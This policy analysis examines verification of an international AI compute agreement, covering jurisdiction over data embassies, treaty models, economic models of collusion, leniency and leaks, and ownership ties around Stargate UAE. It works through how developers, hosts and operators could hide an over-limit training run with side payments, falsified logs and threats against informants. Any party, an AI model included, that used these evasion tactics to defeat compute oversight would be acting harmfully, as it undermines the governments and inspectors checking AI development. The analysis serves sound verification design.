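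- In an extended hub, an approved operator runs the site under the foreign country's law. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that the private-hub provisions would apply here too unless the parties agreed otherwise.
- In a virtual hub, a service provider hosts foreign customers, and the law of each customer's country governs that customer's content. Saudi courts would help enforce final orders from that country.

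The Saudi government could still act against content in a virtual hub if it reasonably believed that hosting that content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state," according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. The cabinet could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security, usually after a transition period.

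Saudi Arabia's data embassy law was not in force by late summer 2026. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law and that Abu Dhabi's G42 was offering foreign governments a digital embassy plan of its own. On August 27, *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) still described the Saudi text as a draft and named Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law.

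These arrangements make the host a weaker witness, but it can still report some breaches. A data embassy needs the host's permits, electricity and customs clearance. According to O'Connell, Saudi Arabia would also keep an official register of hubs and the foreign states attached to them. In Luxembourg, the state provides the space. A host could therefore report that a foreign developer had installed 60,000 chips in a hub declared as a store for tax records.

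A host that agreed to a data embassy would lose its power to investigate on its own. Without one, Saudi police who suspected a breach could search a hall, seize a server or question an engineer, but in a private hub they would need the foreign government's permission. The Saudi draft gives staff broader immunity than Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, which would leave Luxembourg free to interview employees. A data embassy would also give a host that preferred not to know about a breach a respectable legal reason not to investigate.

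A host might also find it harder to report a breach quietly. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for digital embassy agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), any request by the host for access or disclosure would go into a log that an independent body, such as a joint commission, could review. The log protects the home government against spying, but it might also reveal to that government that the host was investigating a breach. An AI agreement could give the verification body the same log, so that it also learned what the host had requested and whether the home government had refused.

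The foreign government does not gain complete control either. Nighat points out that Estonia's data embassy relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and that the Saudi plans depend on American suppliers. Employees of these companies may know what equipment is in the building, and their own governments can question them.

### How existing treaties assign responsibility

Jurisdiction rules determine which governments may act against a breach, but a treaty can require particular governments to act. Two existing treaties assign that duty differently.

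Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their inspection agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Under this model, a state accepts inspections, which the IAEA calls safeguards, on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere." A country therefore can't avoid inspection simply by running its own nuclear program abroad.

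Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a different set of duties. Each member must prohibit, with criminal penalties, any forbidden activity by people or companies on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its citizens who take part anywhere in the world. This last duty covers only individuals, so it does not require a member to punish its companies for what they do abroad, though the member may do so.

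Suppose a developer in California trains a model above the agreed limit in a Gulf data center operated by a Singaporean company. The United States, Singapore and the Gulf host state have all joined an AI agreement modeled on the nuclear text, with large-scale computing in place of nuclear material. The host must declare the site and admit inspectors, because the machines are on its territory.

The duties of the United States and Singapore depend on the meaning of "jurisdiction." If the term includes jurisdiction over companies abroad, the United States must account for the developer's computing and Singapore for the operator's. The verification body could then compare three accounts of the same hall, and a developer that wanted to hide the run would have to make its records match those of two other parties. If the drafters meant only places that a state governs, only the host would have to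 report, and its account might be limited to the size of the site.

The word "control" would probably add little here. The nuclear text refers to activities under a state's control, and a private company's training run isn't under the US government's control merely because the company is American. The word matters more for a data embassy run by a foreign government. That government would have to accept inspections because it controlled the computing, and the host would have to accept them because the site was on its territory. A host that had promised never to enter the site would need the foreign government's consent to let inspectors in, so any data embassy treaty should grant them access from the start.

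Under the chemical wording, the host must make the run a crime and prosecute those responsible. The United States must do the same, mainly because the developer's engineers start and supervise the run from California, so part of the conduct takes place on American soil even though the chips are in the Gulf. If the company moved the engineers to the Gulf to avoid this, the United States would still have to apply its criminal law to any Americans among them, but not to their foreign colleagues or to the company's local subsidiary.

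Singapore would have to prosecute any manager in its territory who knowingly approved the run, and any Singaporean who knowingly took part at the site. These prosecutions would not cover an operator that rented out the chips without knowing what they were for, which is the most likely case because the developer can commit the breach without anyone else's collusion.

The nuclear text gives inspectors a right to information before anyone has proved a violation, whereas Article VII of the chemical weapons treaty leads to prosecutions after someone has uncovered one. An AI agreement would need the nuclear approach to find breaches. It could also adopt Article VII's clause on nationals and extend it to companies, so that a developer couldn't escape its own country's law by using a foreign subsidiary.

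### A host outside the agreement

A treaty does not bind a state that hasn't joined it. If the Gulf host in the example stayed out, it would have no duty to declare the data center, admit inspectors or prohibit the run. If the agreement covered only members' own territory, no government would be responsible for the site, and developers would have a reason to go there. The verification body also couldn't reasonably treat the host's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, since the host never promised to cooperate.

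The nuclear wording would still help if it covered companies abroad. The United States could collect the developer's training records and Singapore the operator's record of chips and hours, and the verification body could compare them. But it could not visit the building to check that the records listed every chip there. Under the chemical wording, the United States would still have to prosecute those who took part from California and any Americans at the site. In either case, enforcement would depend on whether the home government was willing to expose its own developer.

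Members could close much of this gap by forbidding their developers to run large jobs in countries that do not admit inspectors. The host would not have to consent to this rule, but it would lose business by staying out of the agreement. The rule would not bind a developer whose home government had also stayed out.

If the host has joined the agreement and the developer's home government hasn't, the host must enforce the rules against a foreign customer whose government has no duty to help. The developer could avoid those rules by training at home, where the run would be lawful.

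A data embassy could help inspectors in a country that had not joined the AI agreement. Under an agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg, the foreign government decides who may enter the premises. If that government had joined the AI agreement, it could authorize inspectors to visit without asking the host to accept any general duty. The inspectors would still need visas, and the host could end the arrangement, although Luxembourg must give two years' notice.

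The IAEA can also inspect particular nuclear activities or supplies in countries outside a general agreement. Its older rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allow inspections of projects the IAEA supports, of material or equipment from another country if all parties to the deal request inspection, and of some of a state's own activities if that state requests it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each has accepted inspections at particular facilities.

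A supplier country could attach the same kind of condition to AI chips, refusing to export them unless the host let an international body count and monitor them, whether or not the host joined the wider agreement. This would build on the conditions that American export licenses already carry. G42 also gives American partners continuous information about American chips in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy (2026) in Washington. But inspectors would have rights only over chips exported under the condition. No one would have to declare chips from another supplier, or chips imported before the condition existed, even if they were in the next hall.

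## When does adding parties make a secret harder to keep?

A government that can order a company to hand over its records still needs a reason to do so, and the best reason would be a tip from a participant in the breach. Whether the host, the operator or the developer would give that tip depends on what it would gain by staying silent or by reporting, and on what the others can do to change its mind. An extra party is one more possible informant, but it may also have money to buy the others' silence or, if it is a government, the power to punish them for talking. A secret shared by three parties can therefore be safer than one shared by two.

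### What silence is worth to each party

Economists have studied this problem mainly in bribery and in cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Their models start from a comparison that each participant makes. Let b be what a party gains from the breach, p the probability that inspectors detect it, F the penalty if they do, and r what the party would end up with if it reported. The figure r covers everything that follows from reporting: any reward, any penalty that remains, and any business lost. The party stays silent if

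b − pF ≥ r

This is the silence condition. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) uses a similar condition, called the "no-reporting condition," in its model of bribery.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer, a host and an operator all know about a forbidden training run, and each faces a 10 percent chance that inspectors will detect it.

| Party | Gain (b) | Penalty (F) | Expected penalty (pF) | Net gain from silence |
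|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Host | 20 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Operator | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The operator earns an extra fee of 10 and risks a penalty ten times as large, so it expects to gain nothing by staying silent. If it reported the run in return for a full amnesty and gave up its fee, it would also end up with 0. Any reward above 0 would therefore make reporting the better choice for the operator, as long as the parties make no payments to one another. The developer's gain of 80 doesn't help, because the secret is kept only if the condition holds for every party that knows. Under these assumptions, adding a party can never make the secret safer, and it makes the secret less safe whenever the new party has less to gain than the parties already involved.

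The condition applies only to parties that know about the breach. A reward won't influence an operator that doesn't know about it unless the reward also leads the operator to start looking for breaches.

### Buying silence

A developer that stood to gain 80 would share some of it with an operator that would otherwise gain 0, for example by paying a higher fee. The host could contribute too, perhaps through cheap electricity. Economists call such transfers side payments. If the parties can make them freely and nobody accepts less than 0, the developer can give up as much as 80 and the host 15, so the operator could receive up to 95. A reward that only the operator can claim now has to exceed 95, the joint surplus of all three.

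The host's participation has made the secret harder to break. Without it, a reward of just over 80 would have been enough to get the operator to report. But if the host and the developer can also claim the reward, each of the three must get at least as much from silence as from reporting for the secret to hold. They have 95 to share, so with a reward of about 32, at least one of them would gain more by reporting.

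| Who knows | Reward must exceed, if only the operator can claim it | Reward must exceed, if any participant can claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | – | 80 |
| Developer and operator | 80 | 40 |
| Developer, operator and host | 95 | 32 |

The right-hand column falls because each new party adds less to the shared surplus than the reward it could claim. If the host's net gain were 50 instead of 15, the surplus would rise to 130 and the last threshold would rise from 32 to 43, slightly above the two-party threshold. When side payments are free, adding a party makes a secret harder to keep only if that party's net gain is smaller than the reward it could collect by reporting.

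The parties have to hide side payments, which usually costs money and creates evidence. If half of every payment were lost on the way to the operator, the operator could receive only 47.5, and a reward of 48 would turn it against the others. But a developer and an operator already have a commercial contract, and a generous renewal looks much like an ordinary one. A host can hide a payment in a tax break. A customer and its supplier can probably hide payments to each other more easily than any other pair of conspirators.

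A reward has to be larger if governments introduce it after the run has begun. The limit of 95 applies if the parties know about the reward before they start, when each of them can still stay out. Once the run is under way, exposure would make the developer's penalty of 200 certain, while silence would leave only a 10 percent chance of it, so the developer would pay up to 180 to keep the operator quiet. By the same reasoning, the host would pay up to 45, so the reward would have to exceed 225. A reward of 150 would therefore prevent the breach if the parties expected it, but would be too small to expose the breach if they didn't.

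### Why an operator may side with its customer

The proposal to make cloud companies record their customers' computing and report suspicious use would turn the operator into a supervisor. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the French economist Jean Tirole explains why supervisors often protect the people they supervise. Tirole imagines a worker who makes parts, an engineer who checks a sample for faults, and an owner who sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner can observe every payment in the factory, a fixed wage, paid whatever the report contains, is enough to get honest reports. The engineer then has no reason to lie.

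Secret payments change this, because if the owner cuts the worker's pay for faulty parts, the worker and the engineer are better off reporting few faults and splitting the money. In this extreme example the owner learns nothing however much it pays, and might as well not hire an engineer. The owner does better if it can observe some result connected with quality and tie the engineer's pay to it. This suggests that an AI agreement's verification body should check the operator's logs against something the operator doesn't control, such as the grid company's readings.

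Tirole adds that the payments don't have to be money. Workers can avoid strikes that would embarrass their foreman, and defense contractors can later hire the officials who oversaw them. Outsiders may notice such favors but be unable to prove they were payments, since the contractor can always say the official was the best candidate. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledges, but the argument fits data centers well. A developer can reward its operator with a larger contract the next year, and an inspector could not easily prove the reason.

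He also considers who is likely to collude with whom. The worker knows how many parts were faulty and can tell whether the engineer kept a promise to lie, but the owner can't tell whether the engineer was loyal. The engineer also tends to deal with the worker for longer than with the owner, because people at the top of an organization move on more often. An operator and a developer likewise deal with each other every day, while inspectors may visit twice a year.

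A supervisor can sell a false report or a promise not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the second kind of deal to Tirole's model and finds that the people designing the rules can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Records of chips and hours meet that condition because the operator's billing system produces them anyway. Finding out what a customer's code does is expensive, so a developer would have more reason to pay the operator not to try, which would be collusion rather than wilful blindness.

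### Dividing the work among several watchers

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that governments can make a company less likely to capture its regulators by dividing regulatory tasks and information among several of them. This holds even if every regulator is self-interested, because each has less information and so less discretion to use in the company's favor, and competition between them makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

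Third-country hosting splits information in a similar way, between the host's files and the operator's. A developer that wanted both sets of records to support a false declaration would have to collude with both parties. But Laffont and Martimort assume that the regulators make the corrupt offers, and make only offers that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. In a data center, a rich developer might make the offers, so their result gives only loose support to the idea that two watchers are safer than one. They also assume that the regulators are separate, which would not be true of a host and an operator it owns.

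The quality of the host's institutions also matters. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, find that separating powers to prevent corruption is worth more in developing countries, but that the same conditions make it more expensive to set up. An AI agreement might therefore gain most from independent customs, grid and data protection offices in the hosts where they would be hardest to maintain.

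### Leniency and its side effects

Authorities can also change r directly through leniency, which reduces or waives the penalty for a participant who reports, usually only the first to do so. The United States introduced leniency for cartels in 1978 and extended it in 1993 to companies that come forward after an investigation has begun. Leniency makes the silence condition harder to meet because it raises the payoff from reporting and makes each participant fear that another will report first, which raises p for everyone.

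Most of the research supports the idea that leniency makes collusion harder. Harrington (2012) reviewed the work up to then and concluded that leniency generally has this effect in economists' models, and that laboratory experiments suggest the same. It is much harder to show that a real program has reduced the number of cartels, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. The same literature also describes several ways a badly designed program can help the people it targets.

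The basic problem with leniency, identified by Motta and Polo (2003) in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, is that a lower fine for confessing also makes the offense cheaper. In their model, companies can agree never to confess, or agree to confess whenever an investigation opens, pay the reduced fine, stop colluding for a while and then start again. Leniency may encourage the second kind of cartel. Motta and Polo still recommend it for an authority that can't afford to deter every cartel, because confessions end more cartels and free investigators for new cases.

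Motta and Polo also find that the offer has to remain open after an investigation starts. In their model, leniency offered only beforehand has no effect. With a 10 percent chance of detection, silence is worth 0 to the invented operator, so it won't confess for a reduced penalty of 40. Once inspectors arrive and the chance of detection rises to 80 percent, silence is worth 10 − 80, or −70, so the operator does better to give up its fee and pay 40. Leniency of this kind needs credible inspections, and Motta and Polo add that it fails if the authority has so few resources that guilty companies don't expect it to prove its case.

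A reward can work without an inspection. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* argues that the best program would use the fines on the other participants to reward the first one to report. He calls this "courageous" leniency, while "moderate" leniency only reduces or cancels a penalty. In the example, an operator that reported would receive the developer's fine of 200 and the host's fine of 50. The total of 250 is more than the 95 that its partners could offer beforehand or the 225 that they would pay after the run had started. Governments have mostly avoided rewards on this scale. Buccirossi and Spagnolo suggest that the reasons are ethical and political, since many people consider it immoral to pay someone who broke the law. They also mention the risk of false reports, which could be serious if a developer's rivals could earn a large reward by accusing it.

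The three parties could also exploit a very large reward. If they trusted one another, they could commit the breach, have the operator report it, and use its 250 reward to repay the others' fines, keeping their combined gain of 130. With a smaller reward, they would have to cover the difference between it and 250 themselves, so the scheme would still be profitable if the reward were above 120. A reward to the operator is therefore useful only between 95 and 120 if the participants keep their gains. If the agreement also took the gains away, for example by having inspectors delete the forbidden model, the useful range would be 95 to 250.

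Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, analyze this danger for two companies that report their own cartel every time. Let a be the share of its fine that the first informant escapes, so a = 1 is a full amnesty and a higher value includes a reward. Each company has an even chance of being first, so on average it pays (1 − a/2) times the fine. If both stayed silent, each would pay p times the fine on average. Reporting every time is cheaper when a exceeds 2(1 − p). If p is 10 percent, a must exceed 1.8, which means a full amnesty plus a reward of more than 80 percent of the fine.

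If both companies could get leniency, each would pay (1 − a) times the fine, and staging reports would be profitable once a exceeded 0.9. A full amnesty for everyone would invite companies to break the rules and confess together. This is the main argument for limiting leniency to the first informant, although Motta and Polo, in an earlier version of their model, found that limit to be a mistake. When only the first informant gets leniency, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 2.7 for three parties, so a larger group finds it harder to profit from staged reports.

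Chen and Rey also cite the competition lawyer Wouter Wils, who worried that companies running several cartels could take turns confessing, so that each escapes its fine in a different market. Wils thought this would be unattractive where individuals can go to prison. A developer and an operator that worked together in four countries could try something similar, with one reporting a breach in Malaysia and the other reporting the next one in the Gulf. Chen and Rey find that the obvious remedy, denying leniency to repeat offenders, can make a leniency program completely ineffective.

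Buccirossi and Spagnolo describe a stranger side effect, which is that leniency can make one-time illegal deals possible. For example, a developer might want to pay an operator in advance for false logs. No court will enforce the bargain, so the operator could keep the money and give inspectors the true logs. Knowing this, the developer wouldn't pay. With leniency, the two sides can record their agreement, and the developer can threaten to confess if the operator doesn't deliver. Buccirossi and Spagnolo call this evidence a "hostage."

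The threat is believable only if the developer would lose no more by confessing than by keeping quiet. With a penalty of 200 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 20, so any program that cuts the developer's penalty for confessing to 20 or less, such as a full amnesty, makes the threat believable. The developer must also prefer silence once the operator has delivered, which it normally will, because confessing would forfeit its profits from the breach.

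A reward for the operator can undo this. In Buccirossi and Spagnolo's version of the condition, a party that is caught loses its bribe and pays a fine. An operator that took a bribe of 30 would expect to keep 27 after a 10 percent chance of losing it, minus an expected fine of 10, which leaves 17. If it could claim a reward above 17 by reporting, it would rather report than forge the logs, and the developer, expecting this, would not offer the bribe. An AI agreement should therefore be generous to operators and hosts, and much less generous to the developer that organized the breach. The rewards and penalties that governments use are far less tidy than those in these models.

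### Accidental leaks

Some secrets come out although nobody decided to sell them. An employee sends a file to the wrong person, hackers publish a company's mail, or an engineer who has fallen out with a manager talks to a journalist. Side payments do little against such leaks. If each of n parties has the same chance q of leaking in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

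1 − (1 − q)^(nt)

The next table uses an invented rate of 5 percent a year for each party.

| Parties that know | Leak within one year | Leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 23% |
| Two | 10% | 40% |
| Three | 14% | 54% |

On these figures, telling a third party turns a secret that would probably last five years into one that probably wouldn't.

There is little evidence on real leak rates. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated them from three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study (in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated), and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and used this to calculate a leak rate for each person who knew. His estimates range from about 4 in a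 million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI.

Grimes gives leak rates per person, while the table gives them per company or government. At the FBI rate, a party would have to tell about 210 people to have a 5 percent chance of leaking in a year. At the PRISM rate, it would have to tell about 12,500. If the developer, the host and the operator each told 20 people, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 7 percent at the FBI rate and about 0.1 percent at the PRISM rate. The invented 5 percent is therefore high for a small, disciplined group. The number of people told matters more than the number of parties, so a host that tells one minister adds less risk than a developer that tells a hundred more engineers.

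His rates have errors in both directions. He used only secrets that came out, which makes people look more talkative than they are. He also deliberately overestimated how many people knew, counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency for PRISM, which makes them look more discreet. His original formula was also wrong when the number of conspirators changed over time, because it allowed the risk of exposure to fall as they died. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with one in which the total risk can only rise. The estimates above assume a constant number of people, so the change doesn't affect them.

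### Why leaks are not independent

The leak formula assumes that each party leaks independently of the others. Shared ownership is the simplest exception. If the host owns the operator, the same few people may decide who learns the secret, and the same security service may guard it. The host and operator together might then leak about as often as one party, and the five-year risk with three nominal parties would be close to 40 percent instead of 54.

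Fear of punishment lowers every party's chance of leaking. Where leakers go to prison, the yearly chance might be 1 percent for each party instead of 5. Three such parties would have a 14 percent chance of a leak within five years, compared with 23 percent for a single party at the 5 percent rate. A developer that moved its computing from a country with a free press and strong whistleblower protection to one with neither could add two parties to the secret and still make a leak less likely.

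Differences between hosts lower the average risk of a leak, even when the average leak rate stays the same. Suppose each party leaks at 1 percent a year in half of all host countries and at 9 percent in the other half, for an average of 5 percent. The five-year risk for three parties is then 14 percent in the first group and 76 percent in the second. That averages 45 percent, compared with 54 percent if every party leaked at 5 percent a year. A developer planning a breach would also probably choose a host where leaks are rarer, so its risk would be lower than the average.

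A common interest has a similar effect, because parties that would all suffer from exposure help contain one another's mistakes. If an engineer at the operator sent a revealing file to a local newspaper, the host's officials could stop the paper from publishing it. That would be a leak under the formula, but the verification body would never hear of it.

The silence condition and the leak formula interact, since every party that might leak raises the chance of detection for the rest. This gives the conspirators a strong reason to keep other parties ignorant. Suppose the three parties in the example tell the landlord, whose staff have a 5 percent chance of leaking in a year. The chance of detection rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. The developer's net gain falls from 80 to 71, the host's from 15 to 12.75, and the operator's from 0 to −4.5, so the operator now wants to leave unless someone pays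 it more. Their joint surplus drops by 15.75, and telling the landlord makes sense only if its help is worth more than that.

### Long relationships and threats

The example so far treats the breach as a single event, but an operator and a developer may work together for ten years. Suppose the operator earns a lawful profit of 6 a year from the developer. Reporting the breach would lose it that profit as well, a total of 60 over ten years (ignoring interest). A reward would then have to exceed 60 even if there were no side payment. An operator with many customers would lose a smaller part of its business, while one that depended on a single developer might lose all of it.

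Long relationships also solve the problem of trust in illegal bargains. A party that expects further profit next year has a reason to keep its promise this year, so the conspirators don't need a hostage. In Chen and Rey's model of two equal companies, ignoring fines, a company that cheats on the cartel earns double for one period and nothing afterwards. Cheating is unprofitable if the company values next period's profit more than half as much as this period's. Few established companies value future profit less than that.

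Tirole notes that some organizations respond by keeping relationships short, moving managers between posts or hiring outside consultants who won't have to work with the same people again. An AI agreement can't rotate the host of a data center, and moving the developer every two years would be very expensive. But it could rotate the auditors who check the operator's logs, which would at least prevent the developer from building a long relationship with them.

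A threat lowers r, the other side of the silence condition. Unlike a bribe, it costs nothing if it succeeds, because nobody has to carry it out. The host can threaten more than any other party to a hosted data center, because it can cancel the operator's license, cut off its power, seize its machines or arrest its managers. If losing the license would cost the operator 120, a reward for informing has to exceed 120 even if the other parties pay the operator nothing, and 215 if they give it their whole surplus. In the example without a host, a reward of just over 80 was enough. Adding this host makes the operator much less likely to inform, even though the host is one more party that could talk.

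A host's threat to punish whoever reports a breach is weaker when more parties know about the breach, because the host has to find out who reported it. The host would know at once if only the operator had the logs that reached the inspectors, but it could only guess if the landlord, a maintenance contractor and the developer's own staff had seen similar figures. A verification body could protect its informants by visiting many sites on a routine schedule, so that an inspection would not by itself reveal a tip. The threat is also limited to what the host controls. A Singaporean operator with one site in the host country can move its managers home before it reports, and would lose the machines but keep the company, whereas a local operator has no home abroad to retreat to.

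Leniency from the verification body may not protect such an operator. Luz and Spagnolo's *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing* describes the same problem in public contracts, where companies that rig bids often bribe officials as well. A company that reports the rigged bids can receive immunity under competition law and still be convicted for the bribes, so it may prefer to say nothing. Spagnolo (2016) recommends a single office where companies and individuals could report all their offenses and receive leniency for all of them. For an operator abroad, the other offense might be a breach of the host's secrecy laws or of its contract with the developer. Only the host can waive its own laws, so an AI agreement would have to require the host to do so, and a host that was hiding a breach would have a strong incentive not to comply.

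The host's power over the operator can also help inspectors. A host that decides to report a breach can make the operator hand over its logs, whatever the developer offers to pay. When an operator depends this heavily on the host, the two will probably both keep the secret or both reveal it, and the host will mostly decide which.

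## Are the parties in the Gulf independent of one another?

Parties are more likely to keep a shared secret when they have the same owner or depend on one another's business. Most of the many companies in the Gulf projects belong to one of two sides. Companies controlled by the Emirati or Saudi state own most of the sites, while American companies supply the chips and run many of the computers. Investments and contracts give the two sides reasons to protect each other. American export rules give them some reasons not to, though fewer since July 2026.

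### Who builds, owns and runs Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of the UAE–US AI Campus, which President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would reach 5 gigawatts, cover 10 square miles and be the largest outside the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

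According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. Nvidia will supply the chips and Cisco the network equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that G42 reportedly owns the site and that its subsidiary Khazna was likely to design and build it. In October 2025 the partners had not yet settled the details of who would run what.

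If the plan holds, G42 is mainly a landlord, while OpenAI is both an operator and the developer. An OpenAI team that trained a forbidden model there would not need an outside operator to keep quiet, except perhaps Oracle, whose staff might see which chips were busy and for how long. But Oracle would lose a great deal by exposing OpenAI, because the two are partners, along with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, in the Stargate joint venture that builds AI infrastructure in the United States.

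The computing on the campus is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and for other cloud providers that the two governments approve. The Emirati state also expects to be a customer. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models.

Construction began in 2025, when only the first 200 megawatts had a completion date, the end of 2026. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that this first phase was still expected to be running by then. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reported the same and put the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

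Even the first 200 megawatts could matter to an AI agreement. Chavez expects about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips in the first gigawatt, but a gigawatt could power several times that many, so the figure probably fits the first 200 megawatts better. The older H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at top speed, so 100,000 of them would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, and probably several weeks at the lower average speeds of real training runs. Blackwell chips are faster and would take less time.

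### G42 and the Emirati state

Unlike Equinix, G42 is controlled by a senior government official, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council's vice-chairman is Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and its members include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. The same small group therefore has a say over OpenAI's landlord, the government's AI policy and a large pool of the state's money.

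A host and a company count as separate parties if one could gain by exposing the other. Suppose the UAE approved an undeclared hall of chips and inspectors offered G42 a reward for reporting it. To collect it, the man who controls G42 would have to expose his brother's government, in which he is responsible for national security. He would share in any penalty on the UAE, and a reward paid to the company would hardly make up for that. The government would face a similar problem in exposing G42. The UAE and G42 should therefore count as one party in any decision to report a breach.

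Chavez is slightly more cautious, calling G42 "effectively" under the UAE's control, since Microsoft owns a minority stake and has a seat on the board. That seat gives an American company some view of G42's business, though a director would not normally see what is running in a particular hall. G42 also has its own engineers and contractors, any of whom could leak information, but they live under the same government, so they are not the independent party that the leak formula assumes.

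Counting the host and G42 as one party matters more for some chips than for others. Under a preliminary agreement reported in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies operating in the country and 100,000 to G42. In the American companies' halls, the landlord would be Emirati but the operator would be a separate party. In G42's halls, the host, landlord and operator would all be the same party, and the only outsider would be a foreign customer, if there was one.

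This matters most for the last of the five breaches, in which the host or operator uses the computers without the developer. G42 could train a model above the agreed limit on its own chips without an independent company seeing its usage records, but in the American halls it would have to get past the companies that run the machines. So the American presence protects an AI agreement better against the host than against the developer.

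### Emirati money and contracts

The companies' interests overlap far beyond the lease. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes two investments, one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and one by the UAE in OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure in the United States. The UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

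OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, with the crown prince watching. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a text from the state news agency, gives the terms:

- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess their risks.
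- The Abu Dhabi government will use them to help officials check applications for permits and certificates against its rules, starting with food imports.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

Inception42 is also a party to the ADNOC and Mubadala agreements. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials will still make the final decisions on permits. The models for the permit project already run on chips in Emirati data centers.

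These agreements give both sides more reason not to report each other's breaches. If G42 reported a forbidden training run by OpenAI, it would damage the company that its subsidiary has just agreed to work with for five years. The Abu Dhabi government would risk losing a service that its offices had begun to use. Gulf funds that bought into OpenAI would lose money if inspectors made it delete a model. OpenAI, in turn, would risk losing a customer, a landlord and perhaps a shareholder if it reported an Emirati breach. The legitimate payments between them would also make a side payment easy to hide.

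Chavez warns that this money could "invert leverage", so that American companies depend on the Gulf instead of the other way round. They might make concessions on governance or human rights to keep funding and customers, and Gulf capital might steer American policy too. Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2024 that a country that houses AI computing gains influence over copyright policy, safety regulation and who can use the chips. If Abu Dhabi wanted spare capacity for an undeclared national model, it would not have to threaten OpenAI, because the company's managers could work out for themselves what they might lose by refusing.

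A host that learns of a developer's breach might also keep quiet so that it can use the information to demand lower prices, more capacity or a new investment. It would lose this leverage once inspectors knew about the breach, so it has more to gain from silence than from reporting, unless the reward for reporting is large or it expects someone else to report first.

As a landlord, G42 would probably not notice an undeclared run in a declared hall. The contracts would matter later, when inspectors asked G42 for power readings and it had to decide whether to provide accurate ones.

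### What American chips and contracts do to the relationship

G42 can supply land, buildings and money, but it still needs Nvidia's chips, and the American government has used that need to set conditions. According to Chavez, the UAE's licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites, require logs and audits, and give American officials a right to inspect. If the final licenses included such terms, the American government gained a right to inspect Emirati data centers, which no international body has.

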